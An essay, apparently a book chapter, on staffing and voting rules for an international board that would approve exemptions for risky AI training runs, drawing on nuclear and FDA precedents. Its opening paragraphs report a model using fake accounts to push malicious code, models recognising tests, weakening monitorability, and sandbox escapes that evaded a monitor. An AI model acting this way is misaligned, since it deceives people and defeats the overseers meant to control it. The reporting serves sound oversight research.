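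Interpretability researchers can look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, both of which a reviewer would need to know.

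Bad test results remain informative even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real. During an AISI test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence.

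Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models have behaved better because of better training or because they are better at recognizing tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A board would face the same question whenever an applicant cited its latest model's good record, so it would need a member who could design an experiment to answer it.

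Models are also becoming harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Without writing down any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reported. The previous best was about six minutes. Reviewers who rely on what a model writes down will therefore miss more of its reasoning.

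In the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, which are closed-off computer environments, Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of test runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all test runs. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, and Anthropic's safeguards were off. A board that plans to pause a training run when something looks wrong should not assume that monitors will always detect the problem.

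Testing can be dangerous too. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. A board that ran its own tests would need a security specialist to secure its own laboratory and to inspect the applicant's.

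How far all this applies to the side-effects model depends on its training data. The model might well recognise a test if it was trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, but it could not if it was trained only on molecules and laboratory results.

### The reactor safeguards committee

Nuclear regulators have judged plans for dangerous machines since the 1950s. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews applications to build and operate reactors and advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decides whether to approve them. The committee reviews many designs twice, first on paper and again before the reactor starts. Staged approval of a training run would work much the same way.

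In 1956, the NRC's predecessor let a company start building the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, although the committee doubted there was enough evidence that the reactor was safe. The agency also kept the committee's letter from the public. In 1957, Congress wrote the committee into law, required it to report on reactor applications, and made those reports public, except for classified material.

The committee has at most 15 members, whom the commission appoints for four-year terms. The members choose their chair and are paid by the day, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2039*. The section that sets up the committee does not list the disciplines it needs, so the commission can change the mix as reactors change. In 2022 the members included materials researcher Ronald Ballinger, risk analyst Vicki Bier, control systems expert Charles Brown, and José March-Leuba, who works on the flow and stability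 of coolant. Another member, Gregory Halnon, had worked for power companies. Nearly all the members were engineers or physical scientists.

A permanent staff supports the committee's members, and the committee can appoint consultants when it needs more expertise. Dennis Bley, who specialises in estimating the probability of accidents, stayed on as a consultant after his membership ended. An exemption board could likewise appoint former members as consultants, keeping their knowledge available without adding permanent seats.

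In May 2025 an executive order required the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to cut the work of its reactor safety committee to the legal minimum and to focus the committee's reviews on what is "unique, novel and noteworthy", according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Before that, the committee had also reviewed general safety problems on its own initiative. It kept the duties that Congress had written into law, so the founders of an exemption board should put the duty to review every application in the treaty itself.

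Engineers can use well-tested physics to calculate how a reactor core will heat up, but no equivalent theory predicts what an AI model will be able to do. An AI board therefore needs more people who run experiments than a reactor board does, and it should expect its forecasts to fail more often.

### Should machine-learning specialists have a majority?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an international panel on AI safety in the Financial Times in 2023. They wanted computer scientists and researchers to staff and lead it, rather than diplomats or political appointees. Schmidt had argued earlier that year that people outside the industry could not understand what the technology could do. Suleyman and Schmidt's argument is the natural case for a board dominated by machine-learning specialists, although their panel would only have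 reported on AI, and they were contrasting scientists with politicians, not with safety engineers.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan want AI researchers to work much more closely with safety engineers. They think everyone with a stake, including developers, regulators and users, should help decide how much risk to tolerate. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, is more sceptical of what safety engineers can offer. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. Part of the disagreement is about bad safety cases, which both sides dislike.

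The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in a 2023 Science editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, that technical methods alone cannot make AI safe, because safety also depends on the institutions and people around a system. They also argued that a much wider range of people should help decide what safety means.

Each side is right about different rows of the table. Sociologists are poorly qualified to judge training code, and engineers are poorly qualified to judge how much risk patients should bear. Equal numbers would not solve this, because the board could still outvote its only chemist on a question of chemistry. A majority of machine-learning specialists would be worse, because they would probably share blind spots and many would have worked for the same few companies.

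The affected public is the hardest group to seat, because one or two people cannot represent everyone a dangerous model might harm. American reactor licensing mostly leaves the public off the expert committee but lets affected people ask for a hearing. Most committees advising the US Food and Drug Administration include a consumer representative, who can usually vote, and a non-voting industry representative. An exemption board could include a public member and also hold hearings. The public member could ask why a risk is acceptable and notice when the experts have stopped explaining their reasoning, while hearings would let patients and other groups speak for themselves.

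### A core and a roster

A board needs some skills for every application and others only for some. A reasonable way to tell them apart is to ask whether the need is clear from the application. Anyone who reads the side-effects application can see that a pharmacologist is needed, so the board can find one after the application arrives. But the application does not mention poisons, so the board would also need a member who thinks of them unprompted.

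On that basis, the smallest sensible core would have about 11 members:

- two training engineers, who would also check the computation;
- two capability evaluators, at least one of whom knows scaling laws;
- one alignment and interpretability researcher;
- one information security specialist, who would also cover cyber misuse;
- one specialist in biological and chemical misuse;
- one safety engineer who has built or reviewed safety cases;
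- one risk analyst;
- one social scientist who studies how organisations fail;
- one public member.

Machine-learning specialists would hold five of the 11 seats. Training and evaluation would get two each because experts in those fields are the most likely to have worked for an applicant and have to recuse themselves. The board should name substitutes in advance for fields with only one seat, or one recusal could leave it with nobody who understands biological weapons.

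The board would draw its other experts from a roster. For the side-effects model, it would call in a drug-safety pharmacologist, a toxicologist, a health economist and someone who has trained models on molecular data. For a self-driving system, it would call in vehicle safety engineers and transport economists instead. All these specialists should see the whole technical file from the start, as far as secrecy allows. A pharmacologist who received only the pharmacology pages would not notice that the developer plans to use far more data than the world's chemical databases contain.

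## How should the board decide when experts disagree?

A board can have every discipline it needs and still split over whether a training run is safe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) at 99%. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts it below 1%, as Field notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The two might well agree about a weather model, but when there is little evidence about an application, board members will rely on their general views of AI.

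### What AI researchers think

The best evidence on how common these views are is the survey behind the 38% figure that Scher and colleagues cite. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each respondent answered one of three randomly assigned questions about humanity's extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

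| What might cause it | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, probably because of how the questions were worded. An exemption board should therefore settle on the exact question its members will answer before they open an application.

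The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Respondents also disagreed about policy: 35% wanted AI progress to slow down, 38% wanted it to speed up, and the rest preferred the current pace. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement, quoted by Scher and colleagues, supporting a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. A board that required such a consensus for each exemption would grant very few.

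Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many others declined for that reason, the results would exaggerate researchers' concern. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this kind of criticism in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025) by pointing out that the invitation did not mention risk and that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little thought.

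A larger survey, which Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, seems to contradict hers. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3% named existential risk when asked for the one thing that worried them most. But a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening.

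Who is asked can matter far more than how the question is worded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to an event at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the first in the table. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' median.

### Eight weeks of argument

Experts might agree if they talked for long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt at this in April and May 2023, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff of the foundation that funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

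Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Both groups read, made forecasts, argued on video calls and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

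One of the best test questions was whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the organisers calculated that knowing the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, but they said real demonstrations of danger would shift their views. A board with 30 days for a review should therefore spend more of that time on tests than on debate.

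*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports somewhat more hopeful accounts from scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and the rest said it was complicated.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start with the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the problematic assumption is that people start with the same beliefs. The sceptics and the worried group clearly started with different ones.

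Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters, one centred on AI as a controllable tool and the other on AI as something that may become an uncontrollable agent. Among those who knew the research on overseeing systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Reading a short passage about AI changed respondents' views very little.

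Experts seem to disagree more about how AI works than about values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the premises in arguments about existential risk by type. Claims about causes made up 40% of the root disagreements and value judgements 11%. Evidence could in principle settle a dispute about causes, though perhaps not before the board has to vote.

### One seat can change the verdict

Suppose five members of a nine-member board think like the median sceptic in the institute's project and four like the median worried participant. The board's middle estimate is 0.12%. Replacing one sceptic with a worried expert raises it to 20%, although nothing about the application has changed. These estimates concern AI as a whole, not a single training run. But the same thing would happen with any board split into two distant groups, so whoever chooses the members can largely determine the verdict.

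Averaging the estimates would make the board less sensitive to one appointment. In this example, the average would rise only from about 9% to about 11%. But a single member who always answered 99% could keep the average above any sensible limit.

It would be safer to divide the appointments so that no government or official fills a majority of the seats. The selectors could also give every candidate the same few practice applications and publish their answers. They could then deliberately choose members with a range of views, and outsiders could check whether they had.

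Board members whose risk estimates differ widely may still vote the same way. One sceptic in the project argued that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. Even the sceptics' median estimate of 0.12% is slightly above one in a thousand, the highest risk a board should accept when the possible loss is a thousand times the benefit.

### The jury theorem

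In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a group is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of them right, and has two conditions:

- each member is more likely than not to vote for the right option;
- the members' votes are independent, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely.

If both hold, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number n of members, each right with probability r, the majority is right with probability

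P = sum of C(n, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n.

If nine board members judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time, which is much better than any single member.

Now suppose four of the nine always vote alike, perhaps because they trained in the same laboratory. When the four are right, which happens 70% of the time, the board needs only one of the other five to be right, and the chance of that is about 99.8%. When the four are wrong, all five others must be right, and the chance of that is 0.7^5, or about 17%. The board is therefore right with probability 0.7 × 0.998 + 0.3 × 0.168, or about 75%, which is barely better than the 70% of a single member.

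The 70% figure is an assumption, since nobody has a record of dangerous runs to test the experts against. If members were right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine members would be right 27% of the time, and adding members would lower that further.

### The price of caution

A simple majority rule treats wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals as equally bad. A board that is more worried about wrongful approvals can require extra votes to approve a run, which makes wrongful approvals rarer but wrongful refusals more common. The results below assume nine independent members who are each right 70% of the time, both about runs that should be exempted and about runs that should not.

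| Votes needed to approve | Dangerous runs approved | Harmless runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 54% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 80% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 96% |

Which row the board should choose depends partly on how many applications are dangerous. If one in ten is dangerous, about 1.2% of the runs approved by a simple majority would be dangerous. Requiring six votes reduces this to 0.4%, and requiring seven reduces it to 0.1%. A board that accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk that an approved run is dangerous would need to require about seven votes, and it would refuse more than half of the harmless runs.

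Adding members or requiring more votes helps much less when members share a mistaken theory. Suppose the theory misleads them on a fifth of applications. Each member is right 30% of the time on those and 80% of the time on the rest, which is still 70% overall. But the majority is now right only about 80% of the time, and a board of nine hundred would do no better. Requiring six votes for approval instead of five would only reduce the share of dangerous runs approved from about 20% to 15%.

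There is good evidence that experts can err in the same direction. In 2022, a tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts to predict AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Both groups underestimated AI, so adding more people like them would not have corrected the forecast.

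In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a survey of experts on another of its panels, held between April and May 2026. The experts forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median forecast was tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, and a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

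### What should members vote on?

The worked examples treat all members as equally good judges, but the nine members will differ in how well they can judge whether a model could help someone make nerve agents. Suppose the board's chemist is right about this 95% of the time and the other eight members 55% of the time. A majority vote would be right only about 73% of the time, so the board would do better to accept the chemist's answer. The board could let specialists assess the claims in their own fields and have the other members vote only after questioning the specialists.

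Voting on each claim separately can also lead a board to approve a model that most members don't think is safe. Say the drug side-effects model is safe only if its training data contain nothing hazardous and nobody can steal it. Three members accept both claims, three accept only the one about the data, and three accept only the one about theft. Each claim passes by six votes to three, yet only three of the nine members think the model is safe. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A cautious board should vote on the claims to find out where its members disagree, then vote separately on the whole run. Only the second vote should be able to grant approval.

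### Scoring the experts

Before voting, members could write down how likely they think each danger is. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Researchers have used it for AI forecasts in several fields, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Anonymity makes it harder for a famous member to sway the others, but the method doesn't give more weight to the members with the best judgment.

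Roger Cooke, a Dutch-based mathematician, designed a method that does. It works like this:

1. Each expert answers a set of test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, giving a range and a middle value for each.
2. The organisers score how often the truth falls where the expert said it would, and how narrow the ranges are.
3. Experts with better scores get more weight on the real question, and those with very poor scores get none.

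If an expert gives ten ranges and is 90% confident in each, about nine should contain the true value. If only four do, the expert is overconfident and would probably receive no weight, however eminent.

Engineers and scientists have used the method to study nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared weighted and unweighted averages in 33 studies, testing them on questions they had held back. The weighted averages did better in 26 studies because their ranges were narrower, but the unweighted ranges contained the true value somewhat more often. That trade-off is worrying for an exemption board, because false precision is more dangerous to its decisions than a wide range.

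The questions used to test experts also need to resemble the one the board must decide. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve had almost no correlation with views on existential risk, so scoring people on short-term questions would not have shown whom to trust about catastrophe. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts did improve accuracy, by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters.

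A board could score its members' forecasts of results they will see every month, such as how well a partly trained model does on the next checkpoint's tests. Those scores would show who understands how abilities emerge during training. The board could use them to guide its forecasts, but it should not use them to weight votes on whether a run might cause a catastrophe.

### Minority opinions and assigned critics

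Dissent can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In experiments that Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues published in 2006, small groups had to choose the best job candidate from information divided among their members. Groups that began in disagreement found the best candidate more often than groups that began in agreement, even if nobody had favoured that candidate at the start. The groups that disagreed shared more of what they knew and discussed it for longer.

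A written minority opinion lets the governments that read the report see the disagreement. Members of the American reactor safeguards committee can attach their own comments to its letters. The exemption board should state one verdict rather than list views, as the whaling scientists tended to, and each dissenter should name the disputed claim and the evidence that would settle it. If that evidence later arrives, the board can check who was right and slowly build a record of experts' accuracy, which nobody has now.

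If nobody dissents, the board could assign one member to argue against approval, a role that all the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case took on. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Afghanistan in August 2021, a Defense Department review concluded that a "red team" to challenge the decision might have prevented the strike, according to *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*. This is weak evidence for assigning a dissenter, because it is easy to say after a disaster that somebody should have objected.

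Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of laboratory studies found that groups decided better with an assigned critic than with a single expert recommendation. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who faced a sincere dissenter came up with better ideas than those who faced someone playing devil's advocate. The board should therefore give the role of critic to the member with the most doubts, if there is one, and otherwise rotate it. The critic also needs staff and time to run tests, because a critic who has only the applicant's file can't test its claims.

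### Refusal by default

If the evidence is inconclusive or the votes fall short, the board needs a default, either approval or refusal. American drug regulation has tried both. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the government objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept the application from taking effect by repeatedly asking for more information. Doctors then discovered that thalidomide had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies abroad. In 1962 Congress required the agency to approve any new drug before it went on sale.

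The old default worked only because one reviewer was stubborn. The book treaty's rule for mid-sized training runs, under which silence counts as approval, would depend on similarly stubborn reviewers.

Refusal by default also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other economists attributed part of the fall to other causes. A board can reduce these drawbacks by setting itself deadlines, publishing what a failed application lacked and letting the developer reapply.

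The board should hear a second application for the same run only if it contains new evidence or a changed design. If the board wrongly approves a dangerous run 2.5% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a developer who applies ten times has about a 22% chance of getting it approved at least once.

The most serious objection to high voting thresholds is that they let one faction block everything. With six votes of nine required, any four members can refuse every application. Three members who always vote no can nearly do the same, because the other six must then all agree, and even a harmless run has only a 12% chance of approval. A unanimity rule gives this power to a single member. In eighteenth-century Poland, any deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel its work, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so. During the 30-year reign of Augustus III, parliament passed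 laws in only one session.

A faction that always votes yes is at least as dangerous, and no voting threshold protects a board against both factions. Three members who always vote yes would raise the chance of approving a dangerous run from 2.5% to about 26%, since only three of the other six would have to wrongly vote yes.

The rules can make blocking harder without lowering the voting threshold. They could require a member who votes no to identify which claim failed and what evidence would fix it. If the developer supplied that evidence, a separate panel could decide whether it met the objection, and members could not then raise the same objection in new words. Members would still be free to vote no, but the process would expose anyone whose demands changed each time they were met. The states could then decline to reappoint that member, though they would be unlikely to do so if they had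 appointed the member to block applications.

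## Which conflicts of interest matter, and do the rules work?

Some members always vote the same way out of conviction, and others because they would gain from the result. If the developer of the drug side-effects model employed one of the nine members, any sensible rule would keep that member out of the case. Most ties are harder to judge because they are smaller or less direct, or because they give the member a reason to refuse the exemption.

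| Tie | Likely bias | Why it is hard to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Salary from a developer | For the employer, against its rivals | Many of the best engineers have one |
| Shares or options | For that company, against its rivals | They can outlast the job by years |
| Consulting fees | For the client | The member may hope for more work |
| Research grants or free computing time | For the giver | The benefit goes to a laboratory, so it may not feel personal |
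| Hope of a future job | For any likely employer | There is nothing to declare yet |
| Work for a rival | Against the applicant | Many rules look only for people who gain from approval |
| Money from a donor | Towards the donor's investments or cause | The member may not know what the donor owns |
| A public position on AI risk | Either way | It may be no more than an opinion |

Free computing time is easy to underestimate as a conflict of interest. Even if the head of a university laboratory never receives any money, a developer that lends the laboratory 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips is providing about $1 million of equipment at 2025 prices, which it can take back.

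A reviewer who expects to need a job in three years has a reason not to antagonize companies that might offer one. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 26 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who had left the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and found that 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. This doesn't show that those reviewers had been lenient, since companies also want people who know the rules.

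### How far Anthropic's shares have spread

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though early employees hold far more than recent ones. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that 600 early employees have more than $100 million each. Former employees hold shares too, so a reviewer who left the company years ago could still have a large financial stake in it.

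Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google has also bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Broadcom about $1 billion. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance it, while Google competes with Anthropic. If Anthropic applied for an exemption, a board member with Google shares could therefore gain from a refusal, because it could hold back a competitor of Google's, but also lose from it, because it could reduce the value of Google's stake in Anthropic. Nobody could say with confidence which effect would be larger.

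Ordinary savers will soon own some of Anthropic as well. The company considered reserving up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*). Index funds and American retirement plans are likely to hold the shares over time (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). A ban on any financial interest, like the one for the seabed commission, could then exclude almost everyone with an American pension.

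The size of a holding matters more than its existence. Suppose a reviewer has $200,000 in a retirement fund that keeps 2% of its money in Anthropic. If a refusal cut the share price by 10%, the reviewer would lose $400, whereas a former engineer with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million. American ethics rules already reflect this difference, since they exempt holdings in diversified funds and generally let an official own up to $15,000 of shares in a company while deciding its case.

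### Is an opinion a conflict of interest?

An expert who has no view on AI risk has probably not thought about it much. Treating every published opinion as a conflict would leave the board with people who know little or have not published their views. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, reviewed the FDA's committees and treated "intellectual bias" as a separate concern from financial conflicts (the National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*).

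American courts distinguish between an opinion about a subject and an opinion about a case. In 1970 an appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order against a group of finishing schools, partly because the agency's chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the case. In 1979 the same court let a later chairman help write rules on television advertising to children, although he had publicly criticised such advertising. The court would have disqualified him only if he had an "unalterably closed mind".

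An exemption board decides individual cases, so a member who has told a newspaper that nobody should train the side-effects model should withdraw from that case. General views on AI risk don't disqualify a member, whether they have written that AI will probably kill everyone or think this is nonsense.

Some general views about AI risk settle every case in advance. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 99% may refuse every application, and someone who finds the idea absurd may approve them all. When candidates judge practice applications, the selectors could also ask what evidence would change their answers, and turn down anyone who can't name any. Similarly, the FDA's rules let it remove an advisory committee member for a "demonstrated bias" that interferes with objective advice.

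An opinion becomes a conflict of interest when a board member would lose something by changing it. A researcher may work for an institute whose donors support it because it opposes AI development, or a consultant may have clients who pay for the view that the dangers are exaggerated. Either would risk their income by changing sides, so the board should treat that income like any other financial tie.

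Members' opinions can also influence a body's work without affecting any vote. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the UN panel's preliminary report focused on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen its priorities.

### What FDA votes show

The best evidence on whether ties affect votes comes from the FDA's advisory committees. Their members are outside experts who vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a new drug. The agency then decides. The company seeking approval is called the sponsor.

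Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings on drugs between 1997 and 2011. She used a statistical model to compare the odds that members with different financial ties would vote for the sponsor. The last column below converts her odds into percentages, assuming that members with no ties vote for the sponsor half the time.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to no ties | Share voting for the sponsor |
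|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The difference between members with no ties and members with ties to several firms could easily be chance (p = 0.48). The other two differences are unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03 and p = 0.005). Members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks for it alone, also voted in its favour more often, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

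These results don't prove that money changed anyone's vote, since a company may invite scientists onto its advisory board because they already like its drug. But a member who reliably favours one applicant is a problem either way, so the cause matters less when choosing a board.

Researchers who have taken money from several AI developers may not be safe to admit to an exemption board. When the FDA approves a drug, the sponsor's competitors usually lose sales, so a reviewer's ties to the sponsor and to its competitors can cancel out. But when a board exempts one developer's training run, that developer's competitors can cite the decision in their own applications. A researcher with ties to five developers could therefore favour leniency towards all of them.

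Other studies of FDA committees have found weaker effects or none. Peter Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen, a consumer group, analysed 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. They found only a weak relationship between some ties and votes, and calculated that excluding the members with those ties would not have changed any outcome, Pink Sheet reported. A study that the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no significant link. Pham-Kanter analysed many more votes, which makes a modest effect easier to detect.

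Even a modest effect can decide a close vote. When the FDA's cancer committee reviewed earlier approvals of three immunotherapies, members with waivers for financial conflicts voted to keep those approvals more than three quarters of the time, compared with two thirds for the other members. The result of one of the six votes would have been different without the members with waivers, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*.

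*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and described the evidence linking conflicts to members' votes as mixed. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who speak at meetings. In the studies that measured it, the odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high among speakers with financial conflicts as among other speakers.

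Patient and consumer representatives can also have conflicts of interest. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. (Kanter is the same researcher as Pham-Kanter.) At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group had received money from the sponsor itself. The representatives often did not mention these ties at the meeting. The section of the FDA's disclosure form that covers them, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form.

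An exemption board with a public member would need a better disclosure form, on which members state who funds every organisation in which they have a role. The public member might belong to a patient group that supports a proposed model of drug side effects and also depends on money from a drug company that plans to use it.

### Does disclosure make advice worse?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and most of the others depend on it. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005) found that it can backfire. According to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, they asked 146 students to estimate how much money was in six jars of coins. Half the students were advisers, who could handle the jars for as long as they liked. The others saw each jar for ten seconds and read an adviser's suggestion before making their own estimate.

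The estimators earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 per jar on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the estimators did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. The estimators allowed for some of the exaggeration, but not enough.

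The researchers suggest two explanations. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict may feel free to exaggerate because the other person has been warned. The adviser may also expect the other person to discount the advice, and exaggerate further to make up for it.

Sah later repeated the main study from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up by the same three researchers. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict, but disclosure had little or no effect on the people they advised. Sah's earlier experiments, from 2018, had found that advisers gave less biased advice in some settings, where disclosure reminded them of a professional duty to put clients first. An exemption board could try to get the same effect by having members declare their duty to the public along with their interests, though nobody has tested this on people who license dangerous technology.

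None of these advisers could avoid their conflicts. When advisers can, disclosure leads them to do so, according to research by Loewenstein and Sah that Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014) describes. A scientist who must publish every consulting fee may turn down the next one. But disclosure may deter small ties more easily than large ones. After some American states made payments to doctors public, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more, according to a study that *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites.

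The timing of disclosure matters. If candidates declare their interests before appointment, they can still give up a conflicting fee, and the selectors can still choose somebody else. A declaration made just before a vote comes too late for either, and everyone else has to guess how much to discount the member's views. The European Medicines Agency keeps its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, as Tucker and colleagues note, so outsiders can check them at any time.

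### Recusal, divestment and waiting periods

Recusal works only if somebody finds the conflict. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, says that the FDA relies on what members write on their forms and does not check other sources, which it considers unreliable or not directly relevant. In 2019 the FDA withdrew its public guidance on how it judges financial conflicts, and by March 2026 it had not replaced it. An exemption board should compare members' declarations with company filings and ask developers to list the board members they have paid.

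A member who leaves the room may still influence the members who stay. They will work with that colleague again, and may need the same leniency when their own former employers apply.

Divestment, or selling the shares, removes the financial interest completely, but only if the member can sell. Employees often cannot sell for months after their company goes public, some options cannot be exercised until the holder has worked there longer, and shares in a private company may have no buyer. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the money without telling the owner how it is invested, does not remove the conflict while the owner knows that it still holds the original shares. Selling also does not remove conflicts that come from friendship or loyalty.

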